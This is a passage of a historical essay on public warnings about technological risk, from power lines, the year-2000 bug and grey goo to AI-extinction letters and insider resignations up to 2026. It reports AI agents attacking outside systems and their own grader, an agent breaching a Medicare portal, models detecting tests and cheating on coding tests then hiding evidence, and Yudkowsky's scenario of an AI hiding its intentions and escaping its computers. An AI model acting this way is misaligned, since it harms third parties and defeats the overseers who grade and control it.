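Readers would have learned more by asking how large each effect was and whether anyone had measured the exposure. Asbestos had multiplied the insulation workers' lung cancer deaths by almost seven. A badly chosen comparison group can easily produce a figure of 1.5 or 2, but is very unlikely to produce one near seven. The workers had certainly breathed asbestos, but no one knew what fields the Denver children had lived in. The power-line case was therefore much weaker, though not necessarily wrong, and in 1989 many scientists were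 taking it more seriously than before. Microwave News still defends Brodeur, and its article *Paul Brodeur* concludes that he was right about both asbestos and power lines.

### The two-digit year

Nobody doubted that the year 2000 bug was a real fault. Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s wrote years with two digits because computer memory in 1960 cost about a million times as much as it did in the late 1990s, according to The New York Review of Books. Their programs, or the habit of writing years this way, lasted for decades.

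Suppose a pension program stores years as two digits and calculates a woman's age by subtracting her birth year from the current year. If she was born in 1930, it computes 99 − 30 = 69 in 1999, but 00 − 30 = −30 in 2000. Depending on the code, it may then stop with an error, cancel her pension, or drop the minus sign and treat her as 30. Programs that handled future dates failed sooner. In 1997, a shop terminal might reject a new bank card that expired in "00" because it treated the year as 1900.

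Programmers could expand every year to four digits, or keep two digits and add a rule that, for example, 00 to 29 meant 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 meant 1930 to 1999. Either change was easy to make in one place, but a large bank had tens of millions of lines of code, much of it written by people who had retired. The bank had to find every date in that code and then test that the repaired programs still worked together.

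According to *Time*, Robert Bemer, who helped design the standard code for storing text in computers, had been warning about the year 2000 bug since the early 1970s and had been mocked for it. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, had more success. In September 1993 he published "Doomsday 2000" in *Computerworld*, a trade paper for people who ran companies' computers. He compared them to a driver who can see a crash coming but cannot avoid it.

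De Jager later wrote for the general public. In *You've got to be Kidding!*, De Jager (1997) asked readers to imagine every program in the world stopping work on the same day, with no air traffic and no traffic lights. This was a wild exaggeration, since many programs never use the year, but he made the warning conditional by beginning with the words "Unless they are fixed". His web page carried the name of a company that ran conferences on the problem, and Bemer by then worked for his own repair firm. Readers could reasonably suspect a sales pitch, although companies would naturally pay the people who understood the fault to repair it.

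Governments took the warning seriously. In February 1998 President Bill Clinton appointed John Koskinen to lead a council on the problem, and that October Congress passed a law to protect companies that shared information about their repairs. The federal government spent more than $8 billion. The Commerce Department estimated the total US cost at about $100 billion, and estimates for the world ranged from $200 billion to $600 billion. These totals are uncertain, partly because many firms also replaced old computers that they would soon have replaced anyway.

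### Whether the repairs were necessary

Few systems failed when the year 2000 began. A Pentagon system could not process spy satellite images for several hours, and radiation-monitoring equipment failed at a Japanese nuclear plant without endangering the public. The most serious known error, which went unnoticed until May, was in a hospital computer in Sheffield, England. The computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women false results from a test for Down's syndrome.

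Sceptics argued that if the year 2000 repairs had prevented a disaster, there should have been one somewhere among those who had not made them. Italy, Russia and South Korea had started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, and American officials had expected serious failures there, but little went wrong. The Australian economist John Quiggin added that many schools and small businesses in the English-speaking countries had also prepared little and fared just as well.

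This comparison is a better test than the preparedness paradox usually allows, but it is imperfect. Russia depended less on computers and could run more of its essential services by hand. Countries that started late bought the same software as everyone else, which its makers had already corrected by 1999 at their earlier customers' expense. A school or a small shop could wait for something to fail and then fix it. A bank that miscalculated interest on millions of accounts would have been in much more trouble, because the errors would have spread to other banks before anyone traced them.

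Tests before 2000 had found many faults. Prospect's *The year 2000 bomb* reported that a British consultancy had tested 4,000 popular software packages and found that 64.2 percent could go wrong in some way. But the consultancy counted everything from refusing to start to making an occasional mistake, so the figure is a poor guide to how much damage the faults would have done.

The experience of the low-spending countries is good evidence that the later, more anxious part of the spending achieved little. Much of it went on checking chips in lifts, factories and power stations for faults, and most of those chips did not depend on the year. But banks, airlines and tax offices had repaired their main programs in every rich country, so the comparison cannot show that those repairs were unnecessary. A manager at British Telecom had told *Prospect* that the truth lay somewhere between doomsday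 and a con, which has proved more accurate than either extreme.

### Bill Joy's essay

Three months after the year 2000 began without the predicted computer crashes, *Wired* published a warning by Bill Joy, a computer designer who was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology might make human beings extinct. Nanotechnology is the making of materials and devices measured in nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre.

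Joy's main point was that an engineered organism or a tiny robot might make more of itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also thought the new technologies would be much harder to control than nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large installations that usually only governments can afford. A small group might eventually need only knowledge and a computer, and he expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030. He doubted that anyone could build a reliable defence, so he wanted scientists to give up some lines of research altogether, with inspections to verify it and an oath like the one doctors take.

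For nanotechnology, Joy relied on K. Eric Drexler, an engineer whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Drexler imagined one that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion machines. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. People called this outcome "grey goo".

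The arithmetic is right, but it also applies to bacteria. Some divide every 20 minutes, and the descendants of a single one could outweigh the Earth in two days if they never ran out of food. Drexler answered that a designed machine might be tougher than anything that had evolved, and might eat what bacteria cannot. Nobody could check this without such a machine or a detailed plan for one, and neither existed.

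The essay caused a stir among people in technology. In a reply that July, Sid Karin, who directed a national supercomputing partnership, noted the "buzz" around the essay and Joy's appearance on CNN (Karin 2000). Governments did not give up any research. Clinton had announced a national nanotechnology programme in January 2000, and American spending on it roughly doubled between 2001 and 2004.

### Fat fingers, a prince and the Royal Society

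Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that Drexler's assembler was impossible. To control a chemical reaction, the machine would have to hold many atoms at once, but its fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so there would not be room for all the fingers it needed. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger carrying it and could not be released in the right place.

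Drexler replied in open letters, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the exchange in December 2003. He wrote that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom. His machines would press reactive molecules together in the right position, and the ribosomes in every living cell already build proteins to order without fingers. Smalley answered that ribosomes work only in water and cannot make steel or silicon. Drexler said that his machines would work dry, like a factory. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children.

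Smalley had shown only that the simplest design for an assembler would not work, which was less than he claimed, but Drexler had not shown that a better design would work. A National Research Council committee that examined the idea in 2006 concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such machines would be able to do. By then Drexler had given up much of his original warning. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix wrote that a molecular factory would not need parts that could copy themselves in the wild, so grey goo was very unlikely to happen by accident.

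In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo and wanted scientists to discuss it. He had been reading a report by the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, in which a swarm of tiny robots hunts its makers, had been a bestseller that winter. In June the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Corporate Watch (2004), a campaigning research group, thought he hoped to "park" the controversy.

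Charles wrote in *The Independent on Sunday* on 11 July 2004 that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and that planet-eating robots belonged in science fiction. He was worried about ordinary mistakes with a new technology, and mentioned thalidomide.

The academies published their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (Royal Society, 2004), on 29 July. It put self-replicating machines in an appendix, as too remote to regulate, and treated the effect of nanoparticles on health and the environment as the urgent uncertainty. Some sunscreens already contained nanoparticles. A solid cube one centimetre wide has a surface area of 6 square centimetres. If it is cut into cubes ten nanometres wide, the total surface area is 600 square metres, more than two tennis courts. Chemical reactions take place at surfaces, so a substance that is harmless in a lump may be less so as a very fine powder.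 Particles of that size can also travel deep into the lungs.

The academies wanted regulators to treat a substance in this form as a new chemical, and companies to list it among a product's ingredients. The ETC Group's *UK Report* (2004) called the academies' report a good start, and the Trades Union Congress used it to demand protection for workers. The government accepted much of the report, but its own advisers complained in 2007 that it had spent too little on the safety research.

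Most people noticed none of this. In January 2004, nine months after the stories about Prince Charles, pollsters working for the Royal Society asked about 1,000 British adults whether they had heard of nanotechnology. Only 29 percent said they had, and only 19 percent could define it at all. Of those who could, 68 percent thought it would improve life and 4 percent thought it would make things worse. That spring Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie of North Carolina State University surveyed 1,536 Americans, more than 80 percent of whom had heard little or nothing about the subject. Even so, more of them expected the benefits to outweigh the risks than the reverse. Because so few people had an opinion on nanotechnology, researchers often used it in experiments on how opinions form.

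Nobody has built a self-replicating assembler, so Joy's warning about one remains untested. Some evidence supports the less dramatic warning about particles. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh injected mice with long carbon nanotubes, which are thin and stiff like asbestos fibres, and saw the same kind of inflammation that asbestos causes. In 2014 IARC classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic, the category it had already used for the fields from power lines.

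## Warnings about AI in op-eds and open letters, 2014–2023

In an essay published in 2000, Bill Joy included robots among the technologies that might end the human race. For more than a decade afterward, the people who worried most about intelligent machines wrote mainly for each other, on blogs and in philosophy journals. Their central fear was loss of control. If a company built an AI far more capable than people, with goals slightly different from those its makers intended, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Newspaper readers began to hear about this fear in 2014.

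### Famous names and little policy

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* ran *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an op-ed by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. It began with a new film starring Johnny Depp as a rogue AI and warned readers not to dismiss the idea as science fiction. They argued that nothing in physics makes the human brain the best possible computer. A machine that surpassed it could redesign itself repeatedly, as I. J. Good had suggested in 1965, and might then outwit political leaders or invent weapons that people cannot understand. They wrote that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all".

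They did not explain why a very capable machine would act against people's wishes. Norbert Wiener's argument about badly chosen purposes would have explained this. They named four non-profit institutes and complained that hardly anyone else studied the problem. According to the University of Cambridge (2014), three of the four authors sat on the advisory board of one of these institutes, and Tegmark had just co-founded another, the Future of Life Institute. The author notes under the article mentioned neither connection.

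Hawking's name drew attention to the op-ed, though not all of the coverage took it seriously. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* had a picture caption joking that Cortana, Microsoft's digital assistant, would never harm humanity. The op-ed asked readers to think about what they could do, which gave officials nothing to act on.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for more research on how to make AI reliable and beneficial. Thousands of people eventually signed, including the founders of the AI company DeepMind. The letter was mild and never mentioned extinction, but some reporters presented it as a plan to save mankind from machines. Its main result was research funding. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it awarded its first 37 grants. Governments were less interested, and a White House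 report of October 2016 put human-level AI at least decades away and advised that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

In 2018, Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, published *How the Enlightenment Ends* in *The Atlantic*. He had heard a conference speaker describe a program that would soon challenge the world's best players of the board game Go, and he worried that AI might misread its instructions, change how people think, and reach conclusions that nobody could explain. He admitted that he lacked technical competence, and the essay attracted notice mainly because a statesman had written it. Kissinger proposed a presidential commission. Congress created a commission on AI that August, but Representative Elise Stefanik had introduced a bill for it before the essay appeared, and the commission's members concentrated on keeping the United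 States ahead of China.

### Spring 2023

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Millions of people tried it within weeks and could see for themselves that AI was advancing. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, which scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam.

The Future of Life Institute dated its next big open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, 22 March 2023, and newspapers reported it a week later. The signers called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. People with quite different worries could sign the letter, because the signers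 asked whether humans should let machines spread propaganda, take over all the jobs, or "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the first day of coverage, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. The total later passed 30,000. A few early signatures were fake. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had to announce that he had not signed and disagreed with the premise.

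Many people who signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause did not expect one, though newspaper readers could not have known this from its text. Struckman and Kupiec questioned 37 signers and found that most were not mainly worried about extinction. Some wanted to push regulators, while others hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Tegmark, who helped organise the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he thought were in a "race to the bottom".

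The biologists behind the 1974 moratorium had postponed their own experiments, whereas most of the 2023 signers were asking other people to stop. Musk had incorporated a new AI company two weeks before the letter's date. The pause might have had little effect on OpenAI at first, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini.

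On 29 March, the day most newspapers covered the letter, *TIME* published an op-ed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the letter asked for far too little. The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News brought up both at the White House. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, told him that officials had already addressed the letter's concerns in their Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The document was not binding and dealt with matters such as privacy and discrimination rather than machines escaping control.

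Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this "does not sound good". The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter in the room. People may have been laughing at Doocy's understatement as much as at the prediction. Jean-Pierre laughed too, and complimented his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. She replied that a comprehensive process was in place. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* gave its audience a fuller account of Yudkowsky's views than the people in the room had heard.

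People took Geoffrey Hinton's warnings seriously. On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that he had left Google, where he had worked since it bought his company in 2013. Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for research on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reports that he regretted his life's work and worried about fake images and text, lost jobs, and people who would use AI for "bad things". He had once expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. When CBS asked him about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he said "It's not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

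Hinton had not signed the pause letter. When the *Times* implied that he had left Google to criticise it, he replied on Twitter that he only wanted to speak without considering the effect on the company, which had "acted very responsibly" (Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduces the post). Leaving a senior post is some evidence of sincerity, though Hinton was 75 and also said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. His expertise probably mattered more. Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) called warning about AI a "popular pastime" for famous people like Musk and Kissinger, but noted that insiders were getting particular attention.

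On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Hinton, Russell, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its staff confirmed every signature by email or personal contact, so it avoided the false signatures that had embarrassed the organisers of the pause letter.

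The organisers deliberately kept the text short. They wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, adds that they hoped to widen the range of opinions that people could respectably discuss. Rivals could easily sign the statement because it was a single sentence that proposed no remedy and committed them to nothing.

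### The argument in *TIME*

Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, had been writing about the problem for more than twenty years and had co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The argument of Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, runs roughly as follows:

1. If AI companies continue, they will build a machine much smarter than people, perhaps without noticing when they cross the critical line.
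2. Nobody knows how to make such a machine care about people. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, and they can't read its goals from the numbers.
3. A machine that doesn't care about people would still kill them, because it could use the atoms in their bodies for something else.
4. People would lose the fight, much as an eleventh-century army would lose to a modern one. The machine could get out of its computers, for example by emailing DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes molecules to order.
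5. Solving the safety problem could take thirty years or more, and there would be no second attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

Yudkowsky argued that a six-month pause was not enough. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, governments would close the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system. They would have to keep lowering the limit, because better methods let developers get the same results with less computing.

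The second premise was the least controversial. The signers of the pause letter had also written that not even the creators of these systems could understand or reliably control them. The most important disagreement is over the fifth premise. If AI improves gradually, researchers may be able to make mistakes on weaker systems and correct them in time. Yudkowsky thinks that methods which work on weaker systems will fail on a much smarter one, which could also hide its intentions until it was ready to act. He had little room to defend this view in an op-ed and relied largely on analogies.

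A reader could find each of Yudkowsky's five premises likely without sharing his certainty. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. Yudkowsky distrusts such calculations because a critic can make any prediction look unlikely by splitting it into more steps. But an estimate of 33 percent would still justify drastic action, so the case for a ban does not depend on his certainty.

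Later critics made similar points about the book Eliezer Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares in 2025. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, an article in The Argument, objects that the book rests partly on two important premises it hardly defends, though the article's writer accepts about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say.

### The airstrike sentence

Yudkowsky wrote in the op-ed that if a country outside the agreement was building a large computing cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". That sentence got more attention than any of his premises. He also wrote that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of one.

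Vice took its headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, from these lines in Yudkowsky's *TIME* piece. The headline was a harsh summary of his priorities, but it had a basis in what he wrote. Other people went further and falsely said that he wanted to drop nuclear bombs on data centres or was inciting violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky explains that he meant a conventional airstrike by governments, as a last resort, to enforce an existing ban. *TIME* had given him one day to write the piece. He says he mentioned the airstrike explicitly because unclear threats can start wars, and cites Britain's warnings to Hitler over Poland, which Hitler may have misread.

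The better objection was that Yudkowsky wanted to use force against countries that had never agreed to the ban, when international agreements usually bind only the countries that join them. He conceded on Twitter that this would be extraordinary, but pointed to Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. That attack is a precedent for a strike, but not for a strike on a nuclear power such as Russia, and he had explicitly included nuclear powers.

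Supporters disagreed about whether the bluntness had helped. Some feared that it would alienate politicians and AI researchers who were otherwise sympathetic, and the online argument was mostly about bombs. Others pointed out that a milder article would not have come up at the White House. One supporter sent the op-ed to four friends outside the field. At least two thought it made sense to slow down or add safeguards, though one of them also found the article overwrought. Nobody tested the article's effect more rigorously. It clearly gained Yudkowsky an audience, and in September *TIME* put him on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. It did not lead to the treaty he wanted, but he had not expected it to.

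### The critics' case

The pause letter's first footnote cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors. Within days, the four replied that the letter distracted readers from harms that were already happening, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. They wrote that these harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", not from imaginary digital minds.

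The organisers could answer that they had also asked for company liability, labels on synthetic content and help with economic disruption. The Center for AI Safety said that governments should deal with present harms as well. But the extinction statement mentioned no present harm, and newspapers put extinction in the headlines. Researchers have since tested by experiment whether such headlines make people care less about other harms.

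Other critics thought the premises were unproven. In July BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter in favour of AI. Fortune (2023) quotes its view that the proposed pause was "unrealistic and played into the hands of bad actors", and its chief executive's assurance that AI would not "grow up like The Terminator". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) had already answered part of this. The pause was meant to stop only the training of models larger than GPT-4, which very few companies could do, and to leave other research and existing products alone. A pause this narrow is easier to check, but a company or country could still refuse to join.

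Neither side could appeal to a consensus among experts about whether advanced AI would lead to catastrophe. In 2022 AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading conferences how likely it was that people would fail to control advanced AI and that this would lead to extinction or something comparably bad. The median answer was 10 percent. The median respondent therefore did not dismiss the danger, as some people say experts do, but thought it much less likely than Yudkowsky, who called everyone's death the "obvious" outcome. Only about a sixth of the people contacted replied to the survey, and those who were worried may have been more likely to answer.

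A more cynical objection was that the warnings were good publicity. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, and strict licensing would keep out smaller competitors. These benefits may explain why some executives were comfortable signing the extinction statement. *TIME* reported in June that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken rules that would have applied to it. The objection does not apply to Hinton, who had just left the industry, or to the many university professors who signed. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman had also called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

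Nobody has yet built the kind of machine Yudkowsky described, so his main prediction remains untested. Some of the behaviour he expected has appeared on a small scale. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cites recent systems that usually detect when someone is testing them, and programs that cheat on a coding test and then remove the evidence.

### What the public thought

Polls on AI differ so much in their wording that their results are hard to compare. The table gives American polls, with the key words of each question in quotation marks.

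| Date and pollster | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, Monmouth | How worried are you that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race"? | Very or somewhat 44% |
| June 2018, YouGov for researchers at Oxford | What would the effect of high-level machine intelligence be? | "Extremely bad, possibly human extinction" 12% |
| Dec 2022, Pew | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you "more concerned than excited"? | Yes 38% |
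| Jan 2023, Monmouth | Same question as in 2015 | Very or somewhat 55% |
| Jan 2023, Monmouth | Would computers with AI do "more harm than good" to society? | More harm 41%; more good 9% |
| April 2023, YouGov | How concerned are you that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | Very or somewhat 46% |
| April 2023, YouGov | Do you support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development"? | Support 69% |
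| Aug 2023, Pew | Same question as in December 2022 | Yes 52% |

Monmouth's second poll is the most useful for separating causes because it came two months after ChatGPT's release and two months before the pause letter. The warnings of spring 2023 therefore cannot explain the rise from 44 to 55 percent. ChatGPT may not explain all of it either, since only 60 percent of the people polled had heard of such products, and the 2023 survey included new questions about AI that might have affected the answers.

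Pew's figure rose by 14 points in eight months, while people were using chatbots and reading about extinction. Pew asked about AI in daily life, so some of the new concern was probably about jobs or cheating at school. YouGov's figure of 46 percent came after the pause letter but was lower than Monmouth's in January, perhaps because "cause the end" is a stronger phrase than "pose a threat".

The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity's future. But people can see AI as a threat without considering it a priority. In June, the research group Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans supported the extinction statement, but only 4 percent chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, far behind nuclear war.

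### What governments did

No company paused. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote on behalf of its organisers that the companies had if anything sped up, although lawmakers had been busy. These were the main official steps:

| Date | Step | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license powerful models | Congress has not created a licensing agency |
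| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies promised the White House to test their models before release | The promises were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them |
| 30 October 2023 | President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests | President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| 1–2 November 2023 | At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to cooperate on AI safety | Further summits followed, with broader agendas |
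| 13 March 2024 | The European Parliament passed the AI Act, which includes rules for the most capable general models | Those rules began to apply in August 2025 |

The countries at the Bletchley summit acknowledged that the most capable models might cause "catastrophic" harm, but they did not agree to limit them. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues still report growing participation at the Paris and Delhi summits in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026). The United Nations has also started its own talks on governing AI.

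In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute claimed that its letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". Olle Häggström, a mathematician who signed, told Analytics India Magazine that the letter had succeeded in raising the issue even though nobody paused. But Hurst (2023) notes that ChatGPT and image generators had already caught the public's interest when the letter appeared. The European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) pointed out on the day it covered the letter.

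Hawking's earlier op-ed is a rough comparison. It made much the same claim, and he was better known than almost anyone who signed in 2023, yet governments did nothing about it. The obvious difference is that by 2023 officials and voters could use the technology themselves. ChatGPT would probably have led to hearings and new rules without any open letter, since it raised immediate questions about copyright, schools and false information.

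The warnings more plausibly affected which dangers officials discussed, and Britain is the best example. On 29 March 2023 its government published a plan for AI in which it promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation" and said little about extinction. The day after the extinction statement, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, assured the public that the government was looking at the risk very carefully. A week later he announced the summit, which was about the most powerful models and how people might lose control of them. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said he now saw the summit as the best hope for slowing AI development. But Sunak had already met the heads of the leading AI companies on 24 May, so they may have influenced him privately before they did so publicly.

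The evidence that open letters influenced President Biden's executive order is weaker. The order required companies to report large computing clusters, and the pause letter had called for governments to track them, but policy researchers had been proposing similar measures for years. Biden had also met AI scientists and company heads. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain, and that it had given him more to worry about.

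## AI insiders go public, 2024–2026

The executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI kept running their companies, and Geoffrey Hinton praised Google when he left. In 2024, people who had worked at the leading AI companies began to criticise them by name.

### The letter of June 2024

Jan Leike led OpenAI's research on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox exposed the practice, OpenAI dropped it and he kept the shares.

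On 4 June Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and six signed anonymously. They argued that the public depends on employees to learn about dangerous AI, because companies have little duty to share what they know. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and building a risky AI system is usually legal. The signers wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that kept employees silent, give them an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and accept open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed.

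Readers could support these requests without believing that AI might kill everyone, and legislators could write them into law. California partly did so in September 2025 with SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. The protection covers reports to officials and managers, but not complaints taken to a newspaper.

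### A book and a call for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who did not work for an AI company, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. It made much the same argument as Yudkowsky's *TIME* op-ed but explained at far greater length why there would be no second attempt. They compared advanced AI to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair after launch, and to a nuclear reactor, where a fault can grow faster than the operators can react. Whether AI poses the same kind of problem depends on how suddenly dangerous abilities appear, which the comparisons cannot show. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The book became a bestseller, but no government took up the treaty.

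On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported building it. The first signers included Hinton, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one.

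The institute also commissioned a survey of Americans, in which just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe, and nearly three-quarters wanted development to be slow and heavily regulated (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The institute was campaigning for a ban, and few people would say they opposed waiting for proof of safety. Later polls by organisations with no stake in the result also found wide support for slower development, but much less support for stopping it.

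### Agents that attacked outside systems

By 2026 companies were selling AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, but he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

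In June an OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Later that month *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns that people inside the company raised months before the attacks, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

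In 1960, Norbert Wiener warned about machines that follow a badly chosen purpose, and his best evidence was a checkers program. People who repeated the warning in 2026 could name a company whose computers such machines had attacked. The attack made the subject much harder to dismiss as science fiction, though it did not show that AI could wipe out humanity, just as a dead robin had not shown that DDT causes cancer in people.

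### Jacob Coxon's thread

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Coxon wrote in seven posts that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

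He expected AI systems that could soon hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He wrote that the people building them "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. He thought many people at OpenAI kept going because they had not really taken in the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build it first. He objected to a private company taking such a risk on everyone's behalf.

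Coxon thought that the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace, but that preventing a worldwide race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by urging researchers at the companies to call for different conditions. His complaint was that the companies' safety work could not keep up with the competition. He did not accuse either company of faking that work, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

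The blogger paddo reports in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that the first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Leike's resignation post had reached 6 million in 2024, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, about 1 million. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so the figure includes people who scrolled past and repeat views by the same person. About one view in 210 led to a like. Even so, the 28-to-1 gap between the first post and Leike's similar post on the same network is too large for the counting method to explain.

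### The colleagues who agreed

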